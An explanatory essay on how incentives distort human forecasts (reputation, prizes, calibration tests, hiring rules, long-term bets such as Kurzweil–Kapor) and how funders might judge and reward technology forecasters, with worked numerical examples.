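These audiences all judged a stranger on one forecast and learned the outcome minutes later. People who read a technology forecast in 2026 probably won't remember its wording in 2050, which makes it even easier to fill in a probability that fits the outcome.

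Audiences also reward confidence. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants could learn over many rounds which advisers were habitually overconfident. They discounted those advisers, but much less than they should have. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* suggests that confidence counts for most on questions where people find it hard to put their reasons into words. A good argument can beat a confident manner when the answer can be demonstrated. Nobody can demonstrate in 2026 whether fusion will work commercially in 2050, so confidence should be especially persuasive there. Confidence also combines well with vagueness, since someone who says "fusion will change everything" sounds surer than Ivan without giving a date.

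### Why reputation pulls forecasts towards the consensus

Forecasters who publish numbers may not publish the ones they believe. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sorensen worked out why, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) combines their results in one model. In the model, everyone shares some public information, and each forecaster also has a private analysis. The audience wants to know whose private analysis is good.

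Suppose the public consensus is that solar panels will supply 30% of the world's electricity in 2040. Jun's own analysis says 50%, and he trusts the two equally, so his honest forecast is 40%. If he publishes that, an audience that believes he is honest will infer that his analysis said 50%. But Jun expects the true figure to be 40%, so he expects his analysis to look ten points off. If he publishes 35% instead, the audience will infer that his analysis said 40%, which is the outcome he expects. He can therefore expect to look more skilful by publishing 35%, even though he believes 40%.

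A sensible audience will expect this and stop taking exact figures at face value. Ottaviani and Sorensen show that if Jun cares only about his reputation, he may be able to convey only the direction of his view, such as "more solar than people expect", and not how much more. He may therefore stay vague even when he has a precise opinion and the audience wants to hear it.

The result depends on Jun not knowing how good his own analysis is. If he does know, he can show his confidence in it by making an extreme forecast, which also gives him a reason to exaggerate. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that older, better-established forecasters make more extreme and less accurate forecasts.

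### Why prizes push forecasts the other way

If only the most accurate forecaster gets attention, Jun should move away from the consensus. Near his honest 40%, a small step towards 50% barely lowers his chance of being closest, but it reduces the number of people he would have to share the attention with, because most forecasts cluster near the consensus. In the model's pure contest, he would put 62% of the weight on his own analysis instead of 50%, and publish about 42%.

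Marinovic and colleagues used 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth, published in *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004, to estimate which pressure is stronger. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that would have made their forecasts most accurate. The estimated effect of reputation was close to zero. The exaggeration might not be deliberate, since people who overrate their own analysis would produce the same pattern.

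*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) separates some of these explanations using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 economists forecast the American economy up to a year ahead. They overreacted to new information in general but underreacted to information that everyone had, such as the survey's previous average. People who want to stand out would do this, but people who overreact to all news would not. The same test on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay secret for five years, found neither kind of error. That fits the theory that forecasters want to stand out, though the Federal Reserve is a single institution and may differ in other ways.

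Both groups of researchers think that the survey's members mostly submit the forecasts they have already prepared for clients and the press, even though anonymity should free them to be honest. A funder who promised anonymity to well-known futurists might likewise get the positions they have already stated publicly.

Exaggeration can make the average of many forecasts more precise. Each person leans too far towards a private analysis, but the private errors partly cancel in the average. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the survey's average is 30 to 100% more precise than the average of the members' real beliefs would be, and that the members' real disagreement is 20 to 80% smaller than it appears. An assessor who reads a single forecaster should therefore expect some exaggeration, especially from people whose income depends on attention. Exaggeration may also explain part of Denrell and Fang's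 finding that people who called extreme events had poor records overall.

### How an honest 55% becomes 100%

A prize for first place can distort probabilities much more than this when a forecaster is behind. Suppose Kim trails Lena by 0.20 Brier points with one yes-or-no question left. Both believe the event has a 55% chance, and Lena forecasts 55%.

| Kim's answer | Chance that Kim wins the prize | Expected Brier score on the question |
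|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 0.55 |
| 55% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 55% | 0.45 |

If the event happens, Lena scores 0.2025, and Kim can overtake her only by scoring below 0.0025, which requires an answer above 95%. If it doesn't happen, Lena scores 0.3025, and Kim can overtake her only with an answer below 32%. No single answer lets Kim overtake Lena in both cases, so she backs the likelier outcome and says 100%. This almost doubles her expected error but raises her chance of winning from zero to 55%. MacKay gives a similar example from football, in which a trailing forecaster who believes a win is 55% likely answers 100%.

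Forecasters who are ahead have the opposite temptation, to be too cautious. MacKay was leading his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament when he switched, for the last few games, to more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. His new probabilities nearly matched the bookmakers' odds, which the colleague in second place had been copying throughout. He proposes collecting every forecast before the first result, so that nobody knows who is ahead when making forecasts.

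Asking more questions does not always stop forecasters from hedging. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) imagine an expert who knows that each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance. She competes against novices who say 50% every time and so always score 0.25 per question, where lower is better. If she gives the likelier side its true 90%, she beats them as long as fewer than 30% of the likelier outcomes fail to happen. If she says 70%, she beats them as long as fewer than 40% fail. Since she cares only about finishing first, she hedges, and the paper proves that this remains true however many events there are. It also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about the other's answers.

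A funder can avoid these problems by paying each forecaster in proportion to a proper score, with no prize for the winner or bonus above some threshold. The rewards of fame are harder to change, because publishers, broadcasters and investors mostly want the person who predicted the breakthrough. A forecaster with three predictions due by 2040 therefore has little to lose by making all three extreme.

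### Can an ignorant forecaster pass any test?

Even with thousands of outcomes, an assessor cannot design a calibration test that only real experts can pass. In 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can be almost perfectly calibrated on any sequence of events by choosing forecasts partly at random. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to every test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the many results that followed.

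Randomness would help against an opponent who controlled the weather and wanted to embarrass the forecaster. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. If the forecaster instead chooses at random between 49% and 51%, the opponent can't predict which it will be, and the two are so close that choosing the wrong one hardly affects calibration.

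Sandroni's argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the probabilities behind the weather. The assessor wants a test that passes real experts at least 95% of the time, whatever process produces the events. If the opponent had to announce the probabilities in advance, the forecaster could repeat them and pass at least 95% of the time, because the test passes anyone who reports the truth that often. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that the forecaster can do just as well without the announcement by choosing among strategies at random in the right proportions. Someone who knows only the test can therefore use a random recipe that passes at least 95% of the time, whatever happens.

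The result assumes that the assessor looks only at forecasts and outcomes, is willing to pass a real expert on any conceivable process, and lets the forecaster know the test and randomise. Marinovic and colleagues list some ways to avoid it, such as ruling out some processes in advance or accepting only forecasts that come from a simple enough theory. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that researchers in this field seldom consider what the tester wants the forecasts for. No futurist uses a randomised strategy to pass such a test, but the theorems matter because they imply that a good score cannot prove knowledge unless the assessor assumes something about the world or can compare the forecaster with someone else.

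Comparison changes a lot. Suppose one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities P and the other publishes Q, perhaps at random. If an assessor averages the Bayes factor in favour of the ignorant one over everything that could happen, the result is

average of Q/P = sum of P × (Q/P) = sum of Q = 1

The factor cannot be negative, so it can reach 20 at most one time in 20. The ignorant forecaster therefore has at most a one in 20 chance of leading the real expert by 20 to 1, even with a clever or randomised strategy. An assessor can also look at the occasions when one forecaster said 70% and the other 40%. The event cannot happen at both rates, so at least one forecaster must be wrong about that group.

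This protection works only if one of the two is a real expert. If neither knows anything, the winner is just the less mistaken one. The protection also doesn't make the expert's lead appear any faster, so the two will usually still be close after three or four outcomes.

### One well-timed prediction

Employers and funders usually either hire a forecaster or don't, and that kind of threshold tempts people to exaggerate. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) worked out the best way to make that decision when the forecaster will say anything to be hired, using the example of a politician choosing an election forecaster.

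In the model, an event is equally likely to happen or not, and the forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad. Each period, the forecaster privately receives a clue about the outcome and then reports something. Good forecasters' clues are right more often than bad forecasters' clues. After the last report, the outcome arrives and the employer decides.

If the employer could see the clues themselves, she would check their consistency as well as their accuracy, because a good forecaster's clues agree with one another more often. But anyone can fake consistency by repeating the same answer, so a futurist deserves no credit merely for never changing a prediction. Deb and colleagues prove that no hiring rule without randomness beats asking for one prediction, at a time the employer chooses, and hiring the forecaster if it comes true. Asking how confident the forecaster is doesn't help, since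 a strategic forecaster will name whatever level gives the best chance of being hired.

Timing matters because good and bad forecasters both learn. Suppose a good forecaster's clues are right 80% of the time and a bad one's 60%, and each predicts whatever most of their clues suggest.

| Clues received | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
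| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 24.8 points |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 26.0 points |
| 9 | 98.0% | 73.3% | 24.7 points |
| 51 | almost 100% | about 93% | about 7 points |

The employer should ask for a forecast after five clues. Deb and colleagues compare this to a teacher deciding how long to give students for one hard true-or-false question. Every student guesses if the time is too short and gets it right if the time is too long, so the question separates strong students from weak ones only when the limit is somewhere in between.

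Even at the best moment, one prediction separates good forecasters from bad ones only roughly. An employer who started out 50% sure that a forecaster was good would be 58% sure after a correct prediction and only 15% sure after a wrong one. The test is therefore much better at ruling out bad forecasters than at finding good ones.

An employer can do slightly better by leaving hiring partly to chance. In a version with three periods, the forecaster may predict in the second or wait for the third. A correct prediction in the second period guarantees the job, while a correct one in the third gives only a good chance of it. Forecasters whose first two clues agree predict early, and good forecasters' clues agree more often.

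This is hard to apply to a 30-year forecast. The employer has to wait for the outcome, and the best moment to ask may come long after she needs an answer. If good forecasters in 2026 are right about 2056 only 55% of the time and bad ones 52%, a correct prediction raises the odds that a forecaster is good by less than 6%. She would learn more from a less important question if skilled people already know something about it that others don't.

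The result also holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. Most technology forecasts are about dates, which usually have more than two possible outcomes. For three or more outcomes, Deb and colleagues give an example where a two-step test does better. In the example, good forecasters learn early what will not happen, so the employer first asks them to rule something out and later asks for a prediction. Brooks's "no earlier than" dates are rather like the first step.

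Side bets would make it much easier for an employer to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose that by the deadline good forecasters are right 80% of the time and bad ones 60%, and that the job is worth $50,000 to either. The employer hires only people who accept a bet that pays them $50,000 if their prediction comes true and costs them $200,000 if it doesn't. Good forecasters break even on the bet on average, so they accept. Bad ones lose $50,000 on average, which cancels the value of the job, so a slightly larger bet would make them refuse. Deb and colleagues show that such payments can separate the two types completely in their model. But some honest, skilled forecasters may be unable to risk $200,000.

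### Bets, judges and rules written in advance

A public bet forces people to write down what they mean. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence had not arrived by 2029, the psychologist Gary Marcus offered to bet against it. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) list tests that would settle the question, including one that requires an AI to turn "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" into a form that a computer can check. Other experts joined, and the pool reached $500,000, but Musk did not reply. His prediction had already brought him attention, so he had little to gain from betting on it.

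Even this list leaves room for argument. An AI that converts several famous proofs has not shown that it can convert arbitrary ones, and someone would have to choose which proofs to test. People who write criteria cannot foresee every such case, so they also need to say who decides.

The writer Kevin Kelly offered to host Marcus's bet on Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation project that he and Stewart Brand had set up to keep the terms of such wagers public. When Long Bets launched, Wired reported that it would track a bet for "five years or five decades". Long Bets already hosted Kurzweil's 2002 bet with Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to a charity that the winner chooses.

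*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules that Kurzweil and his opponent agreed on 27 years before their bet's deadline. A committee organises the test, and judges vote after interviewing the computer and human volunteers. The rules proved useful in 2014, when the organisers of a London contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil rejected the claim, although accepting it would have helped his side, and published a transcript showing the chatbot's weaknesses. He expected a long period of dubious claims. Without agreed rules, each could have started an argument about who had won.

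Precise rules also need someone to carry them out. Barnett (2020) put the bet to Metaculus users in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 of them have given Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, and traders there have put his chances at 60%. Some of that gap may reflect doubt that anyone will organise the test in time. Giving the job to a committee deals with the danger that named judges may die or retire, but the foundation must still exist and be willing to do the work.

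Long Bets has attracted fewer serious forecasters than its founders hoped. Gwern Branwen's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* calls it dysfunctional and poorly structured, even as a way of raising money for charity. One problem is that bettors could invest their stakes elsewhere. At 5% a year, $10,000 invested in 2002 would grow to about $37,000 by 2029. If the stakes sit idle, the winner of an even $10,000 bet collects only $20,000 for charity, so even someone certain of winning would raise more by investing the money and donating the proceeds.

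Forecasters who believe that the world may end have a further reason not to bet, since they could not collect if they were right. Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If both survive and Yudkowsky pays, Caplan will earn about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone willing to borrow at that rate would take Yudkowsky's side, so the bet is weak evidence of how likely he thinks doom is. A reader at Econlib (2017) thought the main uncertainty was whether the two men or their estates would remember and bother to settle.

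### Paying people who may not be there

Direct payment for accuracy runs into the same problem of time. Suppose a funder promises a 60-year-old forecaster $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) in 2056, which is a proper rule. She believes that a technology has a 30% chance of arriving by then but says 60%, because the bolder number gets her on television. The exaggeration costs her an average of

(0.6 − 0.3)² × $1,000 = $90

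At 5% a year, $90 in 30 years is worth about $21 today. If she has a one in four chance of living to collect it, the expected cost of exaggerating falls to about $5. To make the same exaggeration cost her $1,000 in today's money, the funder would have to promise nearly $200,000.

Paying her heirs or a favourite charity removes the risk that she dies first, if she cares about them as much as herself, but the 30-year wait still cuts the value of the $90 to $21. A claim that she could sell before 2056 would pay her sooner. But its price would depend on what buyers think, so she would gain by predicting their opinions. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness.

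Reputation may work better than money for people who care about being right in public. Brooks has graded his own dated predictions every year since 2018 without anyone paying him to, though he was free to choose easy ones. Funders have more power than readers because the forecaster wants something from them now. A funder can refuse to consider an application unless it includes a probability, a date and a named person or body to settle the question. Hana would then have to give a probability for fusion before she got the grant.
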